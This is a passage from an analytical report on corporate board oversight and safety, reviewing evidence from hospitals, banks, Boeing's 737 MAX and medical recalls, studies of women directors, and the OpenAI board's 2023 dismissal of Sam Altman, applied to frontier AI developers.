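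Researchers could learn faster by measuring boards' scrutiny instead of accidents. Suppose that boards without independent majorities ask for more testing before 20% of releases, and independent boards do so before 40%. Researchers would need about 80 releases in each group to detect that difference. With six developers in each group, each releasing four models a year, this would take a little over three years, or somewhat longer after allowing for similarities between releases by the same company. The developers would have to disclose what their boards had asked for, and researchers would still not know whether the extra tests had prevented any harm.

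## Boards and safety in hospitals, banks and manufacturing

There are so few AI developers that it could take decades to find out directly whether independent boards make them safer. Other industries offer more evidence. Hospitals count infections and deaths, and hundreds of large financial companies with different kinds of board went through the 2007–2008 crisis. In manufacturing, lawsuits after fatal accidents have made public what some directors did and did not ask about safety.

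### Hospital boards and the quality of care

A hospital board can neglect patients' safety by spending its time on other things. Jha and Epstein surveyed more than 700 chairs of US hospital boards for *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (2010) and found that fewer than half rated quality as one of their top two priorities. O'Reilly reported in *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list* (2009) that only 44% put it among the two main criteria for judging the chief executive. Fewer than two-thirds of the boards discussed it at every meeting, and most spent less than 20% of their time on it.

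HealthLeaders Media reported that hospitals whose chairs gave priority to quality performed better on national measures of care. The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* adds that higher-quality hospitals were twice as likely to emphasise quality when they evaluated their chief executives. The link could exist because boards push managers to improve care, or because managers with good results enjoy presenting them and so get the board interested.

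James Reinertsen, a former hospital chief executive whom O'Reilly interviewed, said that boards tend to think quality is already good and focus on finance and growth. The board of an AI developer could easily do the same. It might spend a whole meeting on contracts for computing power because everyone assumed the safety team had no serious problems.

Jha and Epstein later surveyed board chairs at English hospitals, and 132 of the 171 they approached responded. These chairs knew more about quality of care than their American counterparts and spent a larger share of their time on it. However, the link between a board's engagement and its hospital's performance was generally weaker than in the United States. One possible reason is that when most boards pay attention to quality, attention explains less of the difference between hospitals.

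Chairs in both countries also greatly overestimated how well their own hospitals performed. Directors of AI developers probably have even less to compare their company with. Outside testers who examined several developers' models in the same way could give directors a comparison that their own managers can't.

In *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) examined how a board might affect patient care. According to Healthcare Finance News, they studied boards, managers and clinical quality together at 103 acute hospitals in the United States and England. They scored each hospital's management from 1 to 5 on tasks such as setting targets and monitoring results. Relias Media reports that hospitals in the top half of the researchers' index of board performance had an average management score of 2.98, compared with 2.70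 for the rest. A board score one standard deviation higher was associated with a management score about 0.3 standard deviations higher.

If that last figure were a simple correlation, boards would account for about 9% of the variation in management between hospitals. With a sample of 103, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.46. Better-managed hospitals also had better clinical quality, so boards may improve care by making managers set clearer targets. But the study measured boards, management and quality at hospitals that had chosen their own boards and managers, so it has the same selection problem as the studies of profits.

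*Enhancing board oversight on quality of hospital care* compared 445 American hospitals on 13 board practices, the most common of which was regularly reviewing the hospital's performance. Some practices were associated with better processes of care, lower death rates (after allowing for how ill patients were) or both. One of these was requiring major new clinical programmes to meet criteria for quality. Another was setting certain goals at the "theoretical ideal" level, which for an avoidable infection would presumably be zero cases. Before managers commit to a launch date, an AI developer's board could similarly decide which tests a new model must pass.

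### Board competence and patient safety in England

The most direct test of whether better boards make patients safer gave a disappointing result. In *Do Hospital Boards matter for better, safer, patient care?*, Mannion and colleagues surveyed 334 board members at 95 English hospital trusts, which are NHS organisations that each run one or more hospitals. The members rated their own boards on 65 statements, on topics such as how well the board understood the organisation's culture and handled complex problems. The researchers then compared each board's score with nine results from a national staff survey and 13 measures of safety and quality.

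Staff at trusts with higher-scoring boards were more likely to feel safe raising concerns and to feel confident that the trust would address them. The other seven staff results also tended to be better where boards scored higher, but none of these relationships was statistically significant. Of the 13 measures of safety and quality, only the rate of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals, had a significant relationship with the board's overall score. If boards made no difference and the 13 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about even.

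These boards may still have affected safety in ways the study missed. On average, fewer than four people rated each board, and they were rating themselves. Mannion and colleagues also suggest that the outcome measures may have been too crude, and that any effect may take time to appear. The findings about staff may be more useful to AI developers. An engineer who feels safe raising a concern could give directors information that managers have left out of the board's papers.

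Comparing English hospitals shows little about the effects of board independence, because all their boards have had it. *Roles and behaviours of diligent and dynamic healthcare boards* explains that NHS hospital boards have had a majority of appointed, independent non-executive directors since 1990. This model didn't prevent the severe failings of care at Mid Staffordshire, which led to a public inquiry.

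The NHS has also experimented with "foundation trusts", where a separate board of governors chooses the non-executive directors. *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* notes that people generally see this form of local accountability as weak, and Mannion and colleagues found no difference between the board scores of foundation trusts and other trusts. Anthropic's use of a trust to choose directors has a similar purpose. The English experience is a reason to ask how much the people who appoint directors know, and how willing they are to use that power.

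The evidence for expertise is better. Mannion and colleagues cite American research that linked clinical expertise on boards to better performance, and an English study in which boards with a high proportion of doctors did best on quality of care. Doctors can tell which results should worry them, but they have also spent their careers responsible for patients, so it is hard to know whether their knowledge or their loyalties matter more.

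The research as a whole is still immature. Millar, Mannion and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Board Oversight of Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 122 papers and called the field "relatively inchoate". They found clear differences between the boards of high- and low-performing hospitals, but most of the studies were American surveys taken at a single point in time.

### Why shareholders may want banks to take more risk

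Doctors on hospital boards and bankers on bank boards both bring expertise, but they may use it to benefit different people. A bank's directors owe their duties to the bank and its shareholders, who can gain from risks that fall partly on others.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has safe assets worth $110 million, so its shares are worth $10 million. It could swap those assets for riskier ones that are equally likely to end up worth $130 million or $80 million. The new assets would be worth only $105 million on average, but the value of the shares would rise to $15 million, because shareholders would receive $30 million if the gamble succeeded and nothing if it failed. The depositors, or the government if it insures deposits, would lose $10 million on average.

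Now suppose the directors reconsider and raise $10 million from new investors, which the bank keeps in cash. If the gamble fails, the bank will have $90 million for depositors instead of $80 million. But all the shares together are now worth only $20 million, and the new investors want shares worth the $10 million they paid. The original shareholders are left with $10 million, having lost $5 million to make the depositors safer.

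| Average value, $ million | Original shareholders | Depositors' claims, before any insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe assets | 10 | 100 |
| After the gamble | 15 | 90 |
| After raising new capital | 10 | 95 |

Shareholders in an AI developer have the same protection from losses. For example, a developer worth $20 billion could earn $1 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $2 billion, twice the profit. But even if courts took everything the company had, shareholders would lose only about $20 billion, so their expected loss is about $200 million. A director who cared only about shareholders would vote for the release, even after studying the risk carefully.

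### Independence and expertise in the financial crisis

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) covers 296 banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. Their share returns averaged −29% between January 2007 and September 2008. Companies whose share of independent directors was ten percentage points higher had returns about four points lower, after allowing for size, debt, industry and country.

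Erkens and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that independent directors had encouraged managers to take more risk before the crisis. They found no significant link between board independence and either of two measures of risk, the company's estimated chance of default and how much its share price moved. Companies with more shares held by institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, had taken more risk.

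Erkens and colleagues found a better explanation in what boards did during the crisis. Companies with more independent boards raised more new capital, at a time when their shares were cheap. When companies announced that they were raising capital, their share prices fell by about 2.3% relative to the world market, and the cost of insuring their debts against default also fell. As in the last row of the table, shareholders appear to have paid to make lenders safer. When the researchers left out the 57 companies that had raised capital, the relationship between board independence and returns was no longer significant.

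These boards may have helped their companies survive, even though a study that looked only at share returns would have counted the boards as failures. Companies that raised more capital were less likely than similar companies to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

This gives some support to the idea that independent directors can put caution ahead of shareholders' immediate returns, but it has limits as evidence about AI. Erkens and colleagues counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent, which is looser than the stock exchange rules. The directors may also have acted out of concern for the company's survival or fear of regulators, rather than concern for the public. Most importantly, they acted after the danger had become obvious. The equivalent at an AI developer might be restricting a model only after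 criminals had used it.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve existing plans.

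*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2011), an account of an earlier draft of the paper, gives two possible reasons why financial experts on boards accepted more risk. They may have understood that shareholders gain from risk and acted on their duty to shareholders, or they may have been comfortable with complicated investments because they were familiar with them. The draft covered commercial banks from 2003 to 2008 and linked larger, more independent boards to lower risk, whereas the published paper concentrates on expertise.

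Either reason could apply to an AI developer that fills its board with machine-learning researchers. These directors could spot a weak test that someone without technical training would miss, but they might also be used to the risks or enthusiastic about the technology. In the terms of the bank supervisors' old guidance, they would have the competence for effective challenge but perhaps not the incentive. The hospital studies suggest that expertise can help when the experts are also committed to the people at risk.

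### Risk officers and the Wells Fargo board

A bank can also give more power to the employees who monitor its risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American banks. A bank scored higher, for example, if its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better operating results and higher share returns during it. They also had less "tail risk", the danger of rare but very large losses, and high scores were linked to lower tail risk from 1995 to 2010 as well.

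Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint strong risk officers, so the index may partly measure a bank's general attitude to risk. Even so, the findings support giving an AI developer's chief risk officer enough standing to be heard. An independent board does not guarantee that standing and could even reduce it, as Kim and Lu's research on chief executives who fill senior jobs with allies suggests.

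A board can also state in advance how much risk it will accept, which is called its "risk appetite". Gontarek and Belghitar (2018), in *Risk governance*, found that board practices for setting risk appetite were strongly associated with performance and tail risk at American banks. A bank can express much of its risk appetite as a limit on losses, but an AI developer would have to decide what chance of a serious cyberattack is acceptable. Its estimate of that chance would be much less reliable than a bank's estimate of its losses.

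Wells Fargo's board had a risk committee and consisted almost entirely of independent directors, yet it missed widespread misconduct. In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices in the previous five years. An investigation commissioned by the independent directors concluded in 2017 that the board had learned the number of dismissals only through the settlement.

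A director does not need financial expertise to see that 5,300 dismissals are a problem. The *Los Angeles Times* had reported on the sales pressure in 2013, so directors had a reason to ask for the number. Directors of an AI developer might similarly ask how many times in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised limits. They could understand the answer without being able to read the test logs, if managers had counted the incidents honestly.

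### The legal duty to monitor

Shareholders can sue directors who ignore a danger like this, but they rarely win. The main Delaware case is *Caremark* (1996), named after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments for patient referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. He also wrote that a claim that directors failed in this duty is possibly the hardest kind in corporate law for a shareholder to win.

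In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that shareholders can hold directors liable for failed oversight by showing either that the directors made no attempt to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the problems it revealed. Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who tried to monitor the company but did it badly are normally not liable.

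*Marchand v. Barnhill*, which concerned listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream, showed that the duty still has some force. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The directors argued that the company was subject to food regulations and plant inspections. The court replied that managers' compliance with the regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. Similarly, filing the reports a regulator requires might not protect an AI developer's directors if they never discussed the dangers themselves.

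### What Boeing's board did not ask

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to proceed. She had to assume that the shareholders' account was true, but much of it came from Boeing's own board papers. No committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. The board had no established way to hear employees' safety concerns, and managers told it mainly about production, costs and competition. After the first crash, the board took more than three weeks to hold a call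 about it, and attendance was optional.

Almost all of these directors were independent, and one had run a large airline. The board had approved the plane in 2011, but managers did not ask it to approve a design in which one bad sensor could trigger MCAS. A board that only rules on the proposals managers bring to it can miss such a problem. To discover it, a director would have had to ask which single failures could bring the plane down, or whether pilots knew about every system that could move the controls. After the first crash, the obvious question was whether the plane should keep flying while engineers worked on a fix.

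The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman employees could go to with concerns. Since the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, the money went to Boeing, not to the families of the people who died.

The threat of such a lawsuit gives directors more reason to set up a safety committee than to make it effective. If an AI developer's safety committee received a report every quarter, shareholders would struggle to prove bad faith, even if managers had chosen what the report covered. Because these lawsuits follow disasters, they also give a distorted picture of how boards usually behave. Directors of other manufacturers may have asked just as little about safety and been luckier. Product recalls are more common than plane crashes, so researchers can compare them across many companies,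 as they have done in studies of female directors.

### How similar these industries are to AI development

| | Speed of feedback | Outside regulation | Measuring harm | Directors' expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Often days or weeks | Extensive | Routine counts of infections and deaths | Doctors on many boards |
| Banks | Years, then sudden losses | Extensive, with minimum levels of capital | Financial losses, though wider damage is harder to measure | Financial experts often a minority of independent directors |
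| Aircraft makers | Sometimes years after the design decision | Approval required before passengers fly | Crashes are rare but investigators study each one | Varies, with engineers often on the staff and not the board |
| Frontier AI developers | Hours for some failures, unknown for others | Newer, with few agreed limits on risk | Few precedents, and hard to trace | Few outsiders have direct experience of the models |

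Of the three sectors, hospitals provide the best data but are the least like AI developers. A hospital usually harms patients one at a time, and a board that sees infections rising can act before many more people fall ill. An AI developer's board may have to decide on a release before anyone has been harmed, and any flaw in the model would then be present wherever people used it.

Banks' incentives are closer to those of AI developers. Bank managers can profit for years from a risk that has not yet materialised, and much of the eventual loss may fall on people who had no say. But supervisors can require a bank to hold more capital when it takes more risk, and directors can see how far the bank's capital is above the minimum. An AI developer's directors have no similar measure of their protection against a model that is better at hacking than the tests showed.

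Boeing's decisions about the 737 MAX probably come closest to a decision to release an AI model. Its managers wanted to keep up with a rival, the danger lay in technical details that most directors would not have known to ask about, and the regulator relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking. But investigators recovered the flight recorders and identified the flight-control software MCAS as a common factor within weeks of the second crash. If a criminal used an AI model to plan an attack on a hospital, by contrast, the developer might never find out, and its board would approve the next release believing the last one had gone well.

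## Statistical studies of women and minority directors

Women held about 9% of the board seats at some 1,500 listed American companies between 1996 and 2003 (Adams and Ferreira, 2008, *Women in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Governance and Performance*). By 2020 they held 26% of the seats at the 500 largest companies (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020, *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*). Some boards changed much faster than others, which has let researchers compare them. Most of this research concerns gender, and some of the best-known work on race and ethnicity is about executives, not directors.

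### Why a director's background might matter

Women and minority directors may know things that their colleagues don't, such as how a product affects people from backgrounds the other directors don't share. They may also have fewer social ties to the chief executive. In 2003, women made up about 30% of managers in British companies but only 6% of non-executive directors. If men often get board seats through friends, a woman who gets one may owe it less to such friendships. She may also read the board papers more closely if she expects colleagues to doubt her.

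Several factors could limit how much women and minority directors improve a board's oversight. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued in 1977 that members of a very small minority in a group are highly visible, which can push them to perform well but can also leave them isolated. In 2003, 65% of the companies in Adams and Ferreira's data had a woman on the board, but only 25% had more than one. A more varied board may also argue more, and a chief executive who finds the board harder to manage may share less information with it, as the theory of friendly boards predicts.

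Directors may also think alike whatever their background, because boards choose people who have succeeded in similar careers. In 2012, Renée Adams and Patricia Funk published a survey of directors of Swedish listed companies. The women cared more than the men about other people's welfare and less about power, but they were slightly more willing to take risks. Women in general tend to be more cautious than men, but this survey is a reason not to assume that women directors would be more cautious about releasing a dangerous AI model.

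### Attendance, dismissals and profits

Listed American companies must name any director who attends fewer than 75% of the meetings they should. Adams and Ferreira used these disclosures to study how seriously directors took the job. About 2.4% of directors fell below the threshold in a given year, and women were roughly 30% less likely to do so than comparable men.

Men also had 9% fewer attendance problems when women's share of the board was about eight percentage points higher. Adams and Ferreira considered whether any diligent colleague might have this effect. Newly appointed men also attend well, but their presence had no reliable effect on the other men's attendance. *Spillover effects of women on boards* (Sila and Gonzalez, 2015) found that men's attendance was also better if they worked with women on other companies' boards.

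Dismissals of chief executives are a better test of scrutiny than attendance, because a director can attend every meeting without asking a useful question. Adams and Ferreira estimated that a large fall in the share price raised the chance that the chief executive would leave by about 10 percentage points if the board had no women, and by about 15 points if women held 40% of the seats. The second figure is an extrapolation, because few boards in the sample had nearly that many women. Women in the sample were also more likely than men to sit on audit and nominating committees, but less likely to sit on the committee that sets executives' pay.

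These findings may no longer hold. Posmanick (2020), in *Women in the boardroom and their impact on governance and performance*, repeated the analysis with data up to 2017 and presented preliminary results at a conference. From 2004 to 2017, women's attendance was no better than men's, and men's attendance was no better when they served with women. Boards with more women were no quicker to replace a chief executive after poor returns. Even for the original period, his estimate of this last effect was about a third the size of the original estimate and was not statistically significant. Stricter governance rules may have made all boards more diligent, which could explain the later results, but his slides include no test of this.

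The results for profit depend heavily on the method. This table gives the estimated change in a company's annual return on assets, in percentage points, when women's share of the board rises by ten points.

| Method | Original study, 1996–2003 | Replication, 1996–2003 | Replication, 2004–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing different companies | +0.6 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| Comparing each company with itself over time | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
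| Using male directors' contacts with women directors | −23.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 |

In the original study, companies with more women directors are more profitable in a simple comparison between companies, but the estimate turns negative when each company is followed over time. Larger companies have more women on their boards and differ from smaller ones in many other ways, and following the same company controls for the differences that don't change.

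The method in the last row tries to account for the possibility that performance affects who joins a board. Men who sit with women on other boards may be more likely to recruit women to their own. If these contacts affect a company's results only by bringing women onto its board, researchers can use them to isolate the effect of women directors. But the original estimate is hard to believe, because it implies that adding one woman to a board of ten would turn a 5% return into an 18% loss. When Adams and Ferreira controlled for how many other boards the men sat on, the estimated fall shrank from 23 percentage points to about 8.

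Adams and Ferreira concluded that women directors monitor managers more closely, and that this harms companies that already have strong governance. They found signs of a benefit at companies with many defences against a takeover, where managers have less to fear from shareholders. Many AI developers are also well protected from takeovers, so they might benefit from closer monitoring. However, the evidence for this benefit only just passed a lenient statistical test, and it concerns the gain to shareholders.

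Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find smaller effects. In *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance* (2015), Corinne Post and Kris Byron combined 140 studies and found that having more women on a board had a small positive correlation with accounting profits and almost none with stock market performance. Boards with more women also tended to be more involved in monitoring and strategy. Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues, in *Does Gender Matter?* (2015), used stricter criteria to select 20 studies of about 3,000 companies. They found a correlation of 0.01 between the share of women on boards and financial performance, which was not statistically significant. Neither meta-analysis can remove the selection problem from the studies it combines.

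### Quotas in Norway and California

Norway offered a way around the selection problem by making companies add women. From January 2008, women had to hold about 40% of the seats on every listed company's board, and a company that refused could face dissolution. Women's average share of board seats rose from 5% in 2001 to 40% by 2008, according to Thorburn, Eckbo and Nygaard, in *Does gender-balancing the board reduce firm value?*

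Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar concluded in *The Changing of the Boards* (2012) that the quota had cost shareholders money. When a minister unexpectedly announced the plan in February 2002, share prices at companies with no women directors fell by about 3.5% relative to their industries, while those at companies with at least one hardly moved. In the following years, companies that had to make larger changes to their boards also lost value relative to their assets. Ahern and Dittmar linked this to younger and less experienced boards.

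Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation effects of Norway's board gender-quota law revisited*, found problems with this evidence. The day investors learned about the quota is hard to identify. If they had partly expected it, or did not take the minister seriously until later, the price changes that week might reflect other news. The later losses are also hard to separate from the effects of the financial crisis, which arrived as the quota took full effect and may have hurt some kinds of company more than others.

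Another problem is that companies' share prices tend to move together. Suppose that 60 companies have no women directors and that chance alone typically moves each one's share price by 8% over the period studied. If these movements are unrelated, the group's average will typically be off by only 1 percentage point, and a 3.5% change would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. But if the correlation between any two companies is 0.1, the average will typically be off by 2.7 points, and a 3.5% change in either direction would happen by luck about one time in five.

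After allowing for such problems, Eckbo and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the quota on share prices or profits. They also found that companies did not enlarge their boards, and saw no sign of a shortage of qualified women. The financial estimates have wide margins of error, however, so they are compatible with a moderate gain or loss. The quota also changed directors' experience and independence as well as their gender, so even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of adding women.

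A 2018 California quota required listed companies headquartered in the state to have at least one woman director, and later up to three. American investors were pressing for the same thing. Cziraki and Robertson (2026), in *Continuity and Change on Corporate Boards*, found that around 2018 women with board experience began to gain more new seats than comparable men, and by 2022 the difference was about 0.1 seats per person. Women were also more likely than men to be joining their first board. Companies mostly waited for men to retire instead of pushing them out, and boards that grew to make room for a woman returned to their old size within three years.

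Today's women directors may differ from the women in the older studies. A woman new to boards may have fewer friends among chief executives, but she may also be less used to challenging them. A woman who sits on four boards has less time to study an AI developer's test results than a woman who sits on one.

Cziraki and Robertson report that courts have since struck down both California's quota and a diversity rule of the Nasdaq stock exchange. A California court ruled against the quota in May 2022, a month after a ruling against a similar state law on directors from racial and sexual minorities. Nasdaq's rule required most of its listed companies to have two diverse directors or explain why they did not. A federal appeals court held in December 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, had no authority to approve the rule. These rules covered Alphabet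 and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which were unlisted at the time. American companies may still choose a diverse board, subject to discrimination law.

### Women directors and faulty medical products

Profit is a poor measure of whether a board protects people outside the company. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) used a more direct one, examining 4,271 medical product recalls between 2002 and 2013. The 92 listed companies studied were all regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sorts recalls into three classes, from class 1 for defects that can kill, such as a dangerous fault in a cardiac stent, to class 3 for defects such as a misprinted label.

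The researchers obtained the number of recalls through a freedom of information request, and senior FDA officials gave them data on timing. They counted the days between a company learning of a defect and starting a recall. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the same title, they compared each company with itself to see whether it acted faster after women's share of the board had risen. They also controlled for changes in other factors, including sales, the number of products, earlier recalls and the independence of the board.

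Women held 14% of board seats on average. When their share was one standard deviation higher, companies started Class I recalls 16 days sooner. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* reports the same 16-day (20%) reduction for a 10% increase in women's representation, which probably means about one more woman on a board of ten.

However, having a single woman on the board made no difference to the speed of these recalls. They were faster only when there were at least two, and faster still with three. Friedman reports in *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards* that companies with women directors acted 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, while Post and colleagues report a difference of almost a month for boards with at least two women. Both the 16-day and 28-day figures imply that a typical company took about 80 days to act on a life-threatening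 defect.

Companies with women directors also made 120% more class 3 recalls than companies without them, or about 12 more each over the whole period. For these recalls, the difference appeared with only one woman on the board. Executives told the researchers that a company can easily hide these defects from regulators, so the additional recalls may well reflect greater honesty. The companies could also have had more defects, although the researchers tried to control for product quality.

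A committee of managers investigates possible recalls and shares its findings with the board, which gives feedback but does not usually make the decision. The researchers interviewed a manager at each of two large companies to find out how directors might influence this process. At one, the committee had three days to show that a recall was unnecessary, otherwise the company went ahead with it. The manager said that the board had set this expectation and that its female directors were particularly concerned about customers' safety. At the other, the committee had to show that a recall was absolutely necessary and had no deadline. Male directors there often asked who would be fired after a recall.

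Two interviews can't show that women directors caused the difference, but they describe a plausible way for a board to affect safety without understanding every technical detail. An AI developer's board could similarly require managers to show that a model is safe before release, rather than require the safety team to show that it is dangerous. A board of any composition could adopt that rule, so if such a rule explains most of the improvement in recalls, introducing it might be quicker than replacing directors.

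Comparing each company with itself can still mislead if other things changed at the same time. Suppose the FDA criticises a company, which then hires a new chief executive. He speeds up recalls and recruits two women to the board. Recalls would be faster after the women joined, even if the women had no effect on their speed. Wowak and colleagues ran further tests, including matching similar companies and checking whether recalls affected the choice of directors. These help, but no such test can rule out every change that might have affected both the board and the recalls.

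The study also did not count injuries, so it can't show how many patients avoided harm because of faster recalls. Withdrawing a device in haste could hurt patients who have no substitute. The study covers only defects that led to a recall, so it can't show how many dangerous products a company kept selling. It also doesn't show whether boards with more women would have refused to launch a defective product.

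It is therefore better evidence about how an AI developer might respond to a dangerous model after release than about the decision to release it. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, so most of any delay would come from deciding whether to do so. If directors could shorten that delay by 16 days, they might prevent a lot of harm. They could do much less if the company had already published the model's weights.

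*Corporate boards with more women in positions of power lead to safer workplaces* (Roddel, 2025) describes a later study that found a similar pattern in workplace injuries at 266 companies from 2002 to 2011. Companies with more women directors later had fewer accidents and injuries, and the relationship was stronger if the women held powerful positions on important committees. This fits the idea that directors need influence as well as good intentions. But Wowak and Post worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

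Nakamura, Paulraj and colleagues (2025) found in *The intriguing effect of women board representation and women power on global supply base risk* that more women on a board might not always mean less risk from a company's suppliers. Women directors with both merit and power did better than those with power alone.

### Evidence on race and ethnicity

In the workplace study, companies with more directors from racial and ethnic minorities also had fewer injuries, and the relationship was stronger when the board had more women. The researchers suggest that both groups bring perspectives on safety that boards tend to overlook. This is some of the most relevant evidence on ethnicity, but it comes from an extension of a study designed around women, and the data end in 2011.

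Research on ethnicity and profit is weaker. Adams and Ferreira cite a 2003 study by Carter, Simkins and Simpson, which found that companies with more women and minority directors had higher market values relative to their assets. They point out that the study did not fully account for differences between companies, or for the possibility that success leads companies to diversify their boards. Their own positive correlation for women disappeared when they tried to correct for these problems, so the one for ethnicity might too.

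In a more famous series of reports from 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2023, the consultancy McKinsey found that large companies with more ethnically diverse executives had higher profit margins than others in their industries. Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, tried to reproduce this result with the companies in the S&P 500 at the end of 2019. They found no statistically significant relationship between the diversity of executives and financial performance over the previous five years.

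McKinsey chose its own sample of companies around the world, so the difference in samples might explain part of the disagreement. But Green and Hand also object that McKinsey compared diversity with financial results from earlier years, and executives can't have caused profits earned before they arrived. If a company earns record profits from 2015 to 2018 and then recruits more widely in 2019, it would count as a success for diversity under this method. The dispute is about executives, so it is little evidence of whether directors would question them.

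In Sommers's study, racially mixed juries discussed evidence more accurately than all-White ones, but no company-level study has shown that ethnically mixed boards examine managers' papers more carefully. A study of board minutes could test this directly by comparing how often directors on mixed and other boards asked for more information or another option.

### The boards of AI developers

The major AI developers already have women on their boards, but those women have very different relationships with management. At the end of 2025, two of the eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, were women. Both, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Nicole Seligman, came from outside the company. Alphabet's shareholders elected ten directors that year, including two women.

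Anthropic had five directors after Reed Hastings joined in May 2025. Two were women, so the board had the 40% that Norway requires. One of them, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, so the argument that women have fewer ties to management doesn't apply to her. The other, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at Spark Capital, which has invested in Anthropic and could lose money if a release were delayed.

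All three boards had at least two women, the number that seemed to matter for medical recalls, so that threshold cannot explain any difference in how the companies handle safety. No study appears to have linked the gender or ethnicity of AI developers' directors to safety decisions, and there are too few developers for a statistical comparison to help much.

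## The OpenAI board from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI has since built a more elaborate system for overseeing its managers, including a safety committee that can halt a release. People at OpenAI have described what happened in unusual detail, some of them under oath, though we can't tell from one company how boards usually behave.

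### What the directors knew in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. According to an article in The Conversation, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on that board. OpenAI's investors also could not vote to replace directors, as shareholders in an ordinary company can.

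Formally, this made the directors very powerful. Drawing on his experience of several boards, Karnofsky warns in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that nonprofit directors often have great power but spend a few hours a year on the job, know little about the organisation and answer only to one another. He was writing about nonprofits in general, not about OpenAI.

Three of OpenAI's six directors worked there: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Fortune (2023) reported that the other three were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. These outsiders needed at least one insider's vote to form a majority.

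Toner and McCauley have both accused Altman of misleading them. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She also said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

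In Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model, according to a trial report reposted by Sarkariforms. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, Piedmont Exedra reported.

The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo is more serious than the complaint about ChatGPT. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, so managers may not have thought the launch needed a board paper. But a chief executive who wrongly says that a model needs no review can keep the decision from reaching the board.

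Much of the directors' evidence came from an insider, Sutskever. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes about seventy pages of messages, personnel documents and commentary that Sutskever compiled in autumn 2023 and sent to fellow directors as disappearing messages. The material included allegations that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and deceived them about safety procedures.

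Sutskever also supplied the fourth vote, so the outside directors could act only because one of Altman's senior staff gave them both evidence and a majority. An independent board that relies on such help may be unable to act for a long time.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board was firing him and would announce it very soon, according to Brockman's account, which Lawler reported. The board then announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Toner has since said that the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

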